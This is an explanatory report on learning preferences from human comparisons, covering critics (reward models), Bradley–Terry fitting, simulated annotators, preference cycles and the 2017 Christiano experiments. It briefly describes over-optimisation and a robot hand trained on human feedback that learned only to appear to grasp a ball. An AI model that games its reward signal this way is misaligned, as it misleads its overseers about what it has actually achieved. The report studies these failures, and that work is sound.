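# Learning preferences from repeated human comparisons when no reference answers exist, with a small learned critic standing in for annotators

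## What comparisons, references and critics are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system on people's judgements of its work, and suits tasks that have no answer key. People look at two of the system's attempts and say which is better, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains on those predictions. In ordinary reinforcement learning an engineer fixes the objective in advance, but in RLHF, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), people define the objective and keep refining it during training.

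Suppose a company wants a language model to draft replies to customer complaints. One customer writes that her parcel came a week late and that nobody answered her two earlier emails. There is no single correct reply. A short apology with a refund might do, and so might a longer letter that explains what went wrong at the depot. But someone who has worked on the complaints desk for a year can usually say which of two drafts he would rather send.

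### Gold references

A *gold reference* is an answer, label or reward function that people accept as correct, so a program can use it to score outputs without asking anyone.

A *model answer* is a finished output for the system to match. The system can be trained to imitate it, and a program can score new outputs by how closely they resemble it. Translation research has long worked this way. The BLEU score measures how much wording a machine translation shares with a human one. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, count BLEU among the measures that poorly reflect what people want and lead to degenerate outputs when a system optimises them directly. A model can learn a good deal by copying the thousands of old replies the complaints desk has on file, but a new draft may be better than the filed reply even if the two share few words.

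A *correct label* is the right answer to a narrow question, such as what a complaint is about (a late delivery) or how much refund is due (£14.50). Labels make it possible to count errors. When a program can check the answer, a system can train on that check alone. Lambert (2025) calls this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Parts of a complaint reply have correct labels, since a draft that promises the wrong refund is wrong whoever reads it. But two drafts that promise the right refund can still differ in nearly everything else the customer will notice.

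A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to any output, even one nobody has seen before. The score in a video game is an example. A reward function allows more training than other kinds of feedback, because a system can make millions of attempts and get a number for each without involving a person. Most useful work, unlike games, doesn't come with such a function; Leike and colleagues give answering emails as one example. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) suppose that one exists anyway, an "oracular reward" that would return exactly how much a person likes a given output in a given context. They treat it as the standard for both training and evaluation, but accept that it may be inaccessible and that whether human preferences follow any such function is open to challenge. Comparisons are a way to gather evidence about this function.

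### Comparisons and annotators

An *annotator* is a person who supplies comparisons or other labels. A *comparison* is an annotator's statement that one of two outputs is better, that they are equal, or that the annotator cannot compare them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave their annotators these options. They recorded a tie as half a vote for each output and left out the pairs that annotators could not compare.

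Annotators could instead give each draft a mark out of ten, but Chaudhari and colleagues argue that this probably takes more thought and is more prone to inconsistency than a comparison, where the other draft serves as the standard. Annotators can also produce more comparisons in the same time by ranking several drafts. Ranking N drafts gives N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, so four drafts yield six. These six are not independent evidence, since they all concern the same complaint, and Lambert warns that a model trained as if they were independent will overfit. A bare comparison also doesn't show how much better the winner is.

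Learning from human comparisons also relies on an assumption stated by Leike and colleagues that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If that holds, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves. The assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. Asking for an explanation as well usually makes judging the easier task again. Complaint replies mostly satisfy the assumption, but an annotator who cannot see the order history cannot tell whether a draft's account of the delay is true.

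### The annotation loop

The system in training is called the *policy*. In reinforcement learning, where the term comes from, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything seen and done so far. For a language model, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the probabilities depend on the complaint and the reply so far.

In *reinforcement learning*, the policy produces an output and receives a numerical reward for it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. Copying a reference answer teaches the policy one specific response, while training on rewards, as Lambert points out, teaches it what a better response looks like and which kinds to avoid.

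The missing number is what the *critic* supplies. A critic is a learned model that predicts annotators' judgements and takes their place. With one in hand, the *annotation loop* at the complaints desk runs like this:

1. The policy writes two drafts for each of a few hundred complaints.
2. Staff read each pair and record a comparison.
3. Engineers fit the critic to all the comparisons so far, so that it tends to give the higher score to the draft that staff preferred. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one draft depends on the difference between two hidden scores.
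4. The policy writes many more drafts, which no member of staff will read. The critic scores them and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy.
5. The changed policy writes new drafts, staff compare some of those, and the cycle starts again.

The critic reduces annotators' work by scoring drafts that no person reads. This division also separates learning the goal, which the critic does from human judgments, from learning how to achieve it, which the policy does on its own. The two can also learn at the same time. Christiano and colleagues ran policy training, annotation and critic fitting in parallel, with each process passing its latest results to the next.

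Projects differ in how often they repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting the critic and training the policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the main arrangements. In the offline version, engineers collect every comparison on the starting policy's outputs, fit the critic, train the policy and stop. The periodic version works in rounds, each of which gathers comparisons on the newest policy's outputs before the critic is refitted. In the paper, a round is 400 batches of 64 comparisons, or 25,600 comparisons in total. The online version updates both critic and policy slightly after every batch of 64. Introductions to RLHF often present the offline version, which is not strictly a loop because it goes through the steps only once.

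*Drift* is a change over time in the policy's outputs, the annotators, their standards or the critic that makes earlier labels a worse guide, so it is important to go back to people for new comparisons. For example, if staff have only compared clumsy early drafts, their labels don't show what they think of polished ones.

The standard measure of how far training has moved a policy is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is the average of ln(p/q) over the trained policy's outputs, where p is the probability the trained policy gives an output and q is the probability the starting policy gave it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and zero means that the two policies behave identically. If the starting policy opens half its drafts with an apology and the trained one opens 90% that way, the divergence on that feature alone is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37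 nats.

Picking the highest-scoring of n drafts also moves the outputs away from the starting model's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the distance as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for the best of four drafts and about 6 for the best of a thousand.

The usual training objective subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. In the notation of *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the policy maximises

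E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the complaint, y the draft, r the critic's score, π the policy, π_ref a frozen reference copy (typically the policy as it stood before this training), and β a setting for how hard to hold the policy back. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the reason for the restraint: it keeps the policy's outputs within the range the critic knows, and away from gibberish that happens to score well. *Over-optimisation* is the name for training past the point where the critic's scores still rise but human judgements of the outputs fall.

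### What "critic" does and does not mean

"Lightweight annotation critic" is a description, not an established term. Most papers call the critic a *reward model* when it scores a single output; *preference model* and *judge* are also common. Christiano and colleagues wrote "reward predictor", and Gao and colleagues write "proxy reward model" to stress that it stands in for something else. An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to compare or score outputs, with or without further training on human labels. The prompt typically contains the question, both answers and instructions for judging them, much like an annotator's briefing.

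A *lightweight critic* takes few resources to train and run compared with the model it scores or the annotators it replaces, and a critic can be lightweight by one comparison but not the other. Asghari and colleagues build their critics on the same nine-billion-parameter network as the policy, which saves no compute relative to the policy but is presumably still far cheaper than asking a person about every draft.

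"Critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, which causes confusion. In *actor-critic* methods, the actor is the policy and the critic is a *value function*, an estimate of the reward still to come from the current point. Lambert sums up the difference as "How good is this whole answer?" for the reward model and "How much reward remains from here?" for the value function. At the complaints desk, the reward model scores a finished letter, while the value function takes a letter that breaks off after the second sentence and predicts the score the finished one will get. The value function learns from the reward model's scores, never directly from the staff, and is used to make the policy's updates less erratic.

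One system can contain both a value function and a reward model. Christiano and colleagues trained their game-playing policies with an actor-critic algorithm and a separate reward predictor. *The Flip Side of RLHF* notes that recent language-model pipelines often avoid training a separate critic, but "critic" there means the value function, and those pipelines still have a reward model.

A model that writes criticism in prose differs from a critic in this report's sense. Its output is a remark such as "the apology comes too late in the letter", which a person or another model can use to revise the draft. Standard reinforcement learning needs a number, so the remark must be turned into a score or a choice before it can be used as a reward. Some models both write prose and predict a preference. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, train a language model to write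 out its reasoning before it states which output is better. That model is a critic because its final output is a predicted preference.

A human reviewer, such as the supervisor who reads each letter before it goes out, can look up the order, ring the depot, or change her mind about what the company should apologise for. A critic in this sense is a reward model that can do none of this. It receives only the complaint and the draft, and its information about the company's standards comes from past comparisons.

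### Simulated annotators

Many experiments on these loops use a *simulated annotator*, a known reward function or a larger reward model that supplies the labels in place of people. Where a task has a true score, as video games do, the labels can come from that score. The "synthetic oracle" of Christiano and colleagues marked whichever clip had earned more reward as preferred. Language has no true score, so researchers use a reward model's score instead. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of outputs, then trained critics of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. They call the large model the "gold" reward model, a name still in use, though its scores are treated as true only within the experiment.

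Researchers simulate annotators mainly because of cost. Tracing how output quality changes over a training run requires a great many labels at many points, and the effects are often small. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) adds that human labels may be inconsistent when the group of annotators changes between batches, and acknowledges that its own gold model is not the real ground truth. Researchers generally make the simulated annotator much larger than the critic. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates the inability of a network of limited size to capture the complexity of human preferences.

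Simulated annotators leave out several things that matter with people. Gao and colleagues always marked the output with the higher gold score as preferred, so their simulated annotator never made mistakes. Some simulations add them. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, includes tests in which 17.5%, 25% or 35% of labels are reversed. These tests imitate *random error*, mistakes that are independent from one label to the next, but not *systematic error*, a mistake repeated in the same direction, such as a whole complaints desk favouring longer letters. Collecting more labels averages out random error but does not reduce systematic error if the new labels are of the same kind.

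What people choose can also differ from what they want. Annotators sometimes pick an output that only looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. They say the main limitation of their set-up is that it lacks this gap between choices and wants. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another, so a gold model could be easier for a critic to copy than a person would be.

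The simulated annotator is often also used to evaluate the trained policy. In the experiments of Asghari and colleagues, a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro makes the choices that train the policy and is then used to measure how often the policy beats its baseline. If the policy picked up a quirk of that reward model, it would be rewarded for it in both training and evaluation. The researchers argue that using a simulator much larger than the policy makes the simulated choices complex enough for the results to be "more likely to carry over" to people. That is a reason to hope for transfer, but the experiment only measures how well one model learns another's preferences. Separate evidence is needed to show that the results hold for human annotators.

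Few studies directly compare scripted teachers with people, and those that do suggest the differences are hard to predict. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports scores for one method trained on comparisons from each source, over seven datasets of simulated robot tasks. The average score was 78.6 with the scripted teacher and 75.5 with people. Most of that drop came from a single walking dataset, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, while the other differences were about the size of the spread between runs.

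Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran nearly the same experiment twice, once with the language model GPT-4o playing the participants and once with people. Instead of comparing texts, participants revised article summaries to suit an audience while software tried to infer their taste from the revisions. With simulated participants, both inference methods beat a baseline after one round and then stopped improving. With people, only one method improved over the rounds, and the researchers distrust even that result because everyone in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences. Only 30 of the 76 people recruited remained after dropouts and exclusions, too few to say which method is better. Even so, people's revisions clearly differed from GPT-4o's, averaging 88 tokens rather than 157 when the audience was children.

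## How a critic is fitted to comparisons

A comparison records only which draft won, but the critic has to give each draft a number. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two by making a draft's chance of winning proportional to exp(r), where r is its hidden score. When draft A meets draft B, this gives

P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) leaves

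P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

which is the logistic function of the score difference, written σ(r_A − r_B). If the short apology scores 2 and the longer explanation scores 1, the model predicts that staff will prefer the apology with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. A difference of 2 would make it 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points predicts how often one player beats the other.

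The same formula can also be derived from a model of noisy judgement, in which a reader perceives each draft's value with some random error and picks the draft that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly Bradley–Terry. If the errors are normally distributed, the result is the similar Thurstone–Mosteller model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a model in which each draft has a distribution of scores.

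### The loss and the gradient step

Engineers fit the critic by making the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model, which is the same as minimising the *cross-entropy loss*. For one comparison the loss is

−[μ_A ln P(A preferred) + μ_B ln P(B preferred)],

where μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the annotator chose A, and the reverse if the annotator chose B. A tie sets both to 0.5. The slope of the loss with respect to A's score is P(A preferred) − μ_A, and the slope for B's score is the same number with the opposite sign. Each training step moves the scores against the slope.

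With scores of 2 and 1 and a step size of 0.1, the three possible labels have these effects:

| Label | Loss | New score of A | New score of B | New P(A preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred | 0.31 | 2.03 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| B preferred | 1.31 | 1.93 | 1.07 | 0.70 |
| Tie | 0.81 | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.72 |

The disagreeing label moves the scores almost three times as far as the agreeing one, because the critic had given it a probability of only 0.27. The more confident the critic was, the further a contrary label moves the scores, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues built a 10% chance of a random answer into their model. In a real critic, the step changes the network's parameters rather than the two scores directly, so the scores of similar letters move as well. This is how the critic learns to score drafts nobody has read, but it also means that a wrong label affects the scores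 of other letters.

If 73% of annotators choose A over B, the training updates that raise A's relative score and those that lower it cancel when A scores 1 higher than B, so the critic settles at that difference. If every annotator chooses A, no updates lower its relative score, and the difference would grow without limit unless training penalizes large scores or large parameters.

### What the scores leave undetermined

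Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only their difference. Comparisons therefore can't determine where the critic's zero is. At the complaints desk, where staff only compare two replies to the same complaint, each complaint could have its own arbitrary zero. A reply that scores 3 on a lost parcel is not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on a rude driver. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the critic's rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation before training on them.

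The scale is ambiguous too. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated annotators, multiplies the values by a "rationality constant" before applying the logistic function. When the constant is zero, the annotator chooses at random, and as it grows, the choices approach perfect consistency. Doubling the constant and halving every value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so a large gap between fitted scores may reflect a large difference in quality or just careful annotators. The scale matters in training because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the weight of the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model.

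A tie is useful because it moves the critic's scores for the two clips closer together. In experiments by Lee and colleagues on a hard task with a simulated four-legged walker, policies were better when annotators marked near-equal clips as ties than when they always named the winner correctly. Skipping pairs in which neither clip showed the wanted behaviour also helped. Wrong labels often hurt performance badly.

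These calculations assume that every output has one hidden value, that this value is the same for all annotators, that choices depend only on the difference between values, and that a video clip's value is the sum of its steps' values.

### Does every output have one value?

Suppose staff compare three letters and prefer the apology to the explanation, the explanation to the gift voucher, and the voucher to the apology. To match these preferences, each letter would have to score higher than the next, but the score differences around the cycle always add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. If each letter beats the next 70% of the time, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison.

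*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) shows the failure on artificial data whose labels form such rings, with honesty beating truthfulness, truthfulness beating helpfulness and helpfulness beating honesty. Bradley–Terry critics correctly predicted between 50% and 62.9% of the choices, and the paper's own model predicted all of them. But a critic that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a ring right, so a large gap was certain. The test shows what each model can represent but does not measure how often people's preferences form rings.

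The rings found in real data have several possible explanations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, attributes them to different attributes dominating different comparisons. For example, tone may decide one pair and the size of the refund another. Rings can also come from pooling the choices of people who are each consistent. If one clerk ranks the letters apology, explanation, voucher, a second ranks them explanation, voucher, apology, and a third ranks them voucher, apology, explanation, then a majority prefers the apology to the explanation, the explanation to the voucher, and the voucher to the apology. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits a mixture of orderings to such pooled choices and recovers the separate orderings, though its choices came from language models, not people.

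The third explanation for cycles is noise. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles from preference data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concludes that most observed cycles are noise. This is some evidence, but it isn't decisive, because a ranking cannot represent cycles, so deleting them would probably make rankings work better even if some of them were real.

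One alternative keeps the Bradley–Terry difference and adds a term for cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give each draft a score r and also a vector v, and replace the score difference with

r_A − r_B + v_Aᵀ W v_B,

where W is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when A and B swap places. In two dimensions, with vectors of length one, the simplest such term is the sine of the angle between them. Put the three letters 120 degrees apart and the term is 0.87 for every comparison around the ring, and σ(0.87) is 0.70, which is the pattern Bradley–Terry could not fit. The ordinary scores are still needed. Huang and colleagues prove that, with vectors of any fixed size, some cycles leave no room for a letter that beats every member of the cycle.

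Their critic, built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it, improved on the baselines by 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Such a small gain is little evidence that cycles cause most of a critic's mistakes on ordinary comparisons. The extra term also complicates policy training, because there is no longer a single score to maximise. Researchers instead treat training as a two-player game and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

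### Do choices depend only on the difference in value?

How lopsided a vote is depends on how easy the two texts are to compare, as well as on how much they differ in value. Two drafts that are identical except for a missing "sorry" are easy to compare, even if the word matters little. Two completely different letters may be hard to compare, even if one is much better. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for this, since it treats a lopsided vote as a large difference in value and a close vote as a small one.

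Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an example of this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Fixing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice both win almost 100% of comparisons, so the model treats them as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, so the critic has to infer how often annotators would prefer one draft to the other from choices between similar drafts.

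Whitfill and Slocum also checked the logistic shape directly. They argue that under Bradley–Terry, the amounts people would pay to replace one response with another should follow a logistic distribution. Five labellers stated these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts were more concentrated around the middle than in a logistic distribution, with fewer large values. This is evidence against the exact formula, but a model with the wrong curve can still rank responses correctly.

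### What the critic learns when annotators disagree

Disagreement between annotators causes worse errors than the shape of the curve. Suppose 60% of annotators think draft A is better than draft B by 1 unit, and 40% think B is better by 5 units. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units. But if each annotator just picks the draft they like better, the comparisons don't record how much stronger the minority's preference is. A wins 60% of them, and the critic scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

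Comparisons can still carry some information about how strongly people prefer a letter if people choose inconsistently. If each annotator chose by the Bradley–Terry formula on their own values, the 60% who slightly prefer A would pick it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who strongly prefer B would pick it more than 99% of the time. A's overall share would drop from 60% to 44%, and B would rank first. The critic's ranking here therefore depends on how decisively people act on slight preferences, which has nothing to do with which letter is better.

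Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the annotator's choice but is not given to the critic, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they had. With hidden context, and enough comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley–Terry critic ranks outputs by *Borda count*, an old voting rule with some odd properties. An output's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other outputs.

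With a third draft, C, in the example, the 60% rank the drafts A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A. Draft A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6. Draft B beats A 40% of the time and C always, for an average of 0.7, so the critic now ranks B first, even though 60% still prefer A to B. The order of two drafts can therefore depend on which other drafts are in the training data.

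Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 0.4 and A is first again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Most users are well off and would mildly prefer something else, so the critic learns to give this information a lower score, and the few who need it lose a great deal. Better fitting would not fix this, because they prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The critic's ranking does match the ranking by average value when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, as they might if people disagreed only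 because of passing moods. The rankings are less likely to match when one group cares intensely about one kind of output. Average value is not always the better goal, however, since it can let a few people with extreme preferences decide for everybody.

### What a split vote means

A 50–50 vote can have several causes, which call for different responses. The annotators might all be unsure, in which case more labels would settle the matter. Half might firmly prefer one draft and half the other, in which case different customers should get different letters. Or none of them might have a preference, but the form required a choice.

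Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices, however many a project collects, cannot distinguish lasting disagreement between annotators from a lack of preference. A full account requires two changes to the form. The first is to ask the same annotator about a pair twice. If two different annotators disagree half the time but each always repeats their own answer, the disagreement is lasting. In the paper's model, the rate at which two annotators disagree minus the rate at which one annotator's two answers differ is exactly half the variance between annotators' average answers. The second change is to let annotators abstain, which shows how many have no preference.

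In a simulation by Saravanan and colleagues, a program had to decide for each pair whether to average out the disagreement, personalise or ask again. With 512 anonymous labels per pair, it did little better than chance. Adding a modest number of repeated labels and labels with an abstain option allowed it to choose reliably. The simulated data were built to match the theory, so the result confirms the logic but doesn't show how real annotators would use an abstain button. Repeated labels are also less informative if annotators remember their earlier answers.

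Repeating a question measures how much lasting disagreement a pair produces, but does not show which groups of annotators cause it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying those groups requires annotators to rank three or more responses, not just choose between two.

### Learning a spread, or asking for strength

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the critic learn a distribution of scores for each output instead of one number. In the simplest version it predicts a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the probability of preferring A becomes

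Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread marks an output on which hidden context matters.

One test used a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without telling the critic which was which. The outputs themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but 53% on the two combined. The lower combined figure showed that the critic lacked information that affected the annotators' choices.

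The spread can also make a critic more cautious. An ordinary critic trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to the safe one on 25.1% of *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick a model into misbehaving. A second version of the distributional critic, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, did worse, at 32.1%. Ranking responses by a pessimistic score from the bottom of each distribution lowered the rate to 13.4%, so the improvement came from the pessimism rather than the distribution alone. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary critic. A distribution also doesn't solve the 60–40 problem, because the critic still learns it from comparisons that don't record how strong each preference is.

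Whitfill and Slocum would measure the strength of each preference directly, by asking labellers how much they would pay and fitting score differences to the answers. On held-out pairs, the squared error in predicting those amounts was 55.92% lower than for a model trained on plain choices, though the comparison somewhat favours their method because only their model had trained on the amounts. Labellers estimated that the question added 6–10% to the time per label. However, the payments were hypothetical, and the method divides each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This puts everyone on a common scale but also erases any real difference in how much people care overall. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem by targeting one developer's preferences rather than a population's.

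Richer labels can also be noisier. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) finds that comparisons give more accurate estimates than numerical scores when the noise in the comparisons is low enough.

### Is a clip worth the sum of its steps?

Christiano and colleagues showed annotators video clips of one to two seconds. Their critic assigned a reward to every step in a clip, and they put the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. This assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward, regardless of when in the clip the rewards occur.

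In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people consider where a clip is heading. In one of their example clips, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and in another, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because only the second contains a collision, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

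One proposal is that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is the value of its starting position minus the sum of its rewards and the value of its final position. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and it starts five steps away, where the value is −5. If it takes two steps towards the goal, its rewards sum to −2 and it ends at a value of −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps away, its rewards also sum to −2, but it ends at a value of −7, so the regret is 4. The two clips would be equal if judged by summed reward alone.

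The undetermined zero becomes a serious problem here. Under the summed-reward model, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the choice between two equally long clips. But if the constant turns −1 per step into +1, the best policy is to never reach the goal. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often make every episode the same length. Regret does not have this problem, because the shift changes which actions are best and therefore which clips people should prefer. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices made by regret always determines the best policies, while choices made by summed reward sometimes do not.

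In one study, participants learned a delivery game with rewards in dollars, and 50 of them gave a total of 1,812 preferences. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for a coin toss, which means they typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts people very well. Policies trained on small sets of preferences came close to the best possible more often with the regret model, while on large sets they always did with both models.

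Regret is harder to use because calculating it requires knowing the best behaviour under every candidate reward function. It also assumes that annotators can recognise good behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) says that regret fits human choices better, but that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to learn. If annotators choose by regret but the critic is fitted as if they chose by summed reward, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that the critic learns the optimal advantage instead of reward, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available.

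The dispute matters much less for complete letters. Knox and colleagues show that the two models coincide when both attempts start from the same position, run to the end and involve no chance events. Two finished letters answering the same complaint meet all three conditions.

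## The 2017 experiments on learning from human comparisons

Several groups had trained programs on human judgements before 2017. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), a trainer signalled approval or disapproval while a program learned to predict the signals and took the action with the highest predicted approval. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used comparisons between two short runs from the same starting point. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the user compared each complete attempt with the best one so far. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) added a model of the user's mistakes.

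The problems were small. Wilson and colleagues trained policies with between 12 and 100 parameters, and a simulated expert made all the comparisons. In *APRIL*, the critic was a weighted sum of the time an attempt spent in each type of situation, and a fixed rule supplied the rankings. The two *APRIL* tasks were driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. On both, about 15 rankings were enough for it to match a method that had learned from an expert's demonstration.

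Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the critic, and worked from raw screen images in the Atari games. They asked people to compare short clips instead of complete attempts, and got most of their human labels from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time.

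### Three processes at once

Policy training, annotation and critic fitting ran at the same time. Because the critic changed while the policy was learning, the same action could earn a different reward later in training. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy's action probabilities directly and had already worked with changing rewards. They used an actor-critic algorithm for Atari and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the size of each update, for the robots. They kept settings known to work on ordinary tasks, but adjusted TRPO's entropy bonus, a small reward for varied actions, because TRPO can explore too little when the reward keeps changing.

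The program cut clips from the policy's latest behaviour and sent them to contractors in pairs. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds in Atari, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to judge a pair. The two clips almost never began in the same state, whereas Wilson and colleagues could start both runs from the same state. One clip might show a player with three lives left and the other a player with one. Contractors were instructed to ignore how the player had got into its situation and pick the clip "in which better things happen".

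The researchers fitted the critic with the Bradley–Terry model. For the robots, the critic was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. For Atari, its input was the last four screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels. These passed through four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and then a layer of 64 units to produce one number.

The researchers trained an *ensemble* of three such critics, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. The reward was the average of the critics' normalised outputs. For each critic, the researchers set aside about 37% of the data to check for overfitting. They adjusted the penalty on large parameters to keep the loss on this held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

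The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show annotators. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it would show, had each critic predict the winner, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose three critics put the left clip's chance of winning at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and at 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45 for another. Both sets of predictions average 0.5, but the variance is 0.107 for the first pair and 0.002 for the second, so the annotator sees the first. Two of the critics make confident, opposite predictions about that pair, so the annotator's label will be evidence against one of them. The clips in the second pair may be equally good.

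Labels came fastest at the beginning of training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons covered clips from an untrained, randomly moving policy. The labelling rate then fell in proportion to 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of frames so far, so it had halved after two million frames. Atari began with 500 comparisons on random play. The critic trained on these before the policy started to learn, which made the policy less likely to irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained critic. The labelling rate then halved by five million frames and fell to a tenth by 45 million. This schedule balanced the need for a good critic early against the need for labels on situations that only a better policy would reach. When people supplied the labels, the schedule was approximate because contractors worked at uneven rates. The Atari critic also trained only on the latest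 3,000 labels, so that old labels would not outweigh new ones.

### Robots and games with a hidden reward

Christiano and colleagues first tested the loop on tasks that already had a reward function. They hid the function from the policy and used it to measure the results. For comparison, they also used it to generate a simulated annotator's labels for training in one condition, and as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning in another.

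To hide the reward, the researchers also had to remove clues to the goal from the environments. A robot simulation normally stops when the robot falls over, which is a clue that falling matters. The researchers replaced such endings with a penalty that the policy had to learn about like everything else. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score, as well as the count of enemy ships in *BeamRider* and the speedometer in *Enduro*.

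The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Five required a body, such as a one-legged hopper, to travel to the right, and the others involved balancing pendulums or reaching for a dot. With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. Depending on the task, reaching the same performance took between one and about two times as many human labels as simulated ones.

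With 1,400 simulated labels, the policies did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, which is odd because the labels contained only information already in that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the critic learned to reward whatever usually comes just before success, which gives the policy an earlier signal. In the conference version, they add that subtle changes in the scale of the rewards, or the entropy bonus, could also explain the difference.

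Human labels clearly beat simulated ones on the Ant task, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. The instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The simulated annotator judged clips by the true reward, which also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful for teaching the robot to walk.

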